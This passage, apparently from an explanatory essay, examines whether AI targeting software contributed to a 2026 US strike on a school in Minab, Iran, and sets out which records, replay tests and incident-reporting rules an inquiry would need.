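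These accounts may be compatible. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed. A system can work as designed, recommend a school as a target because its database still lists the site as a military building, and present the recommendation so smoothly that a tired officer approves it. The combination of software, data and officer has then failed, even though the software has no bug. It is also possible that people had put the site on a target list long before and that Maven only displayed it.

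It isn't clear which language model, if any, was involved at Minab. The Decoder says Claude was built into Maven. But Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before the war began, and the administration later said in a lawsuit that it had used xAI's Grok for strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*. Even if either model was used somewhere in the campaign, that doesn't show it was used at Minab.

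### The unreleased findings and the records an inquiry needs

A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's investigation and submitted an initial report in April. As of early July, Central Command still had the report, and nobody had ordered the third stage of battle damage assessment. Cohen's sources said that not ordering the third stage was unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. One of the sources countered that both reviews could have been done at the same time.

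Democratic senators demanded the findings that month. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by late November.

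To determine what AI contributed, investigators would need at least these records:

- the target's file, with the date of each image and every later edit, including the analyst's note
- the versions of Maven and of any language model in use that day
- the prompts, the data the system retrieved, and its recommendation and ranking
- the warnings it displayed, and who dismissed them and when
- how long each reviewer spent on the target and what else they could see
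- the approvals and the battle damage assessment

They could use these to rerun the recommendation with the school correctly marked. If the system then dropped the site, the old data probably caused the recommendation. If it still recommended the site, the model or the ranking would need further examination. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay reproduces only recorded interactions, so it can't recreate the pressure on the officers. It also requires a working copy of the same model, which the Pentagon may no longer have if it has replaced that version.

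Investigators should also check how often commanders bypassed the same warning for other first-day targets. If they did so for 300 targets, the strike was a foreseeable result of how they ran the campaign. If they did so for only two or three, the reasons for those particular decisions matter more.

### Incident reports

Several existing duties could apply to a case like Minab. The Pentagon's law-of-war directive (2311.01) requires troops to report possible violations, and Pentagon contracts are supposed to extend that duty to contractors in the field. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 created an annual report on civilian casualties. The military services investigate accidents as mishaps. Contractors that handle sensitive defense information generally have 72 hours to report a cyber incident.

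A wrong AI recommendation doesn't by itself trigger any of these reports. If Maven recommends a clinic as a target and an officer rejects it, nobody has died, broken the law or hacked a network, so there may be no report. Yet the rejection provides a known outcome, which monitoring lacks. If a system made 13,000 recommendations in a month and officers rejected 2% of them as mistaken, a one-line note on each rejection would give testers 260 confirmed errors to study.

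Richard and colleagues also recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations, and why. The rejection rate may fall because the system has improved or because operators have stopped paying attention. Planting a few bad recommendations, as testers can do before deployment, would help show which.

No public rule seems to require a unit to tell the vendor, or other units with the same model, about a fault it finds. In the Minab investigation, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid the same mistake. Secrecy about sources and targets is reasonable, but a short warning that a database contains old records would reveal very little.

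People may also have reason to hesitate before reporting bad news. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to Trump's public claims. The finding angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

To get the Minab findings released, a bipartisan group of senators moved to freeze 75% of Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands over its civilian-harm investigations, according to *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion piece in Truthdig. The freeze might produce the report, but it can't recover prompts or dismissed warnings that nobody saved. A law requiring the military to keep such records for every strike that used an AI recommendation, and to send them to an office outside the command that ordered the strike, would help with the next inquiry.
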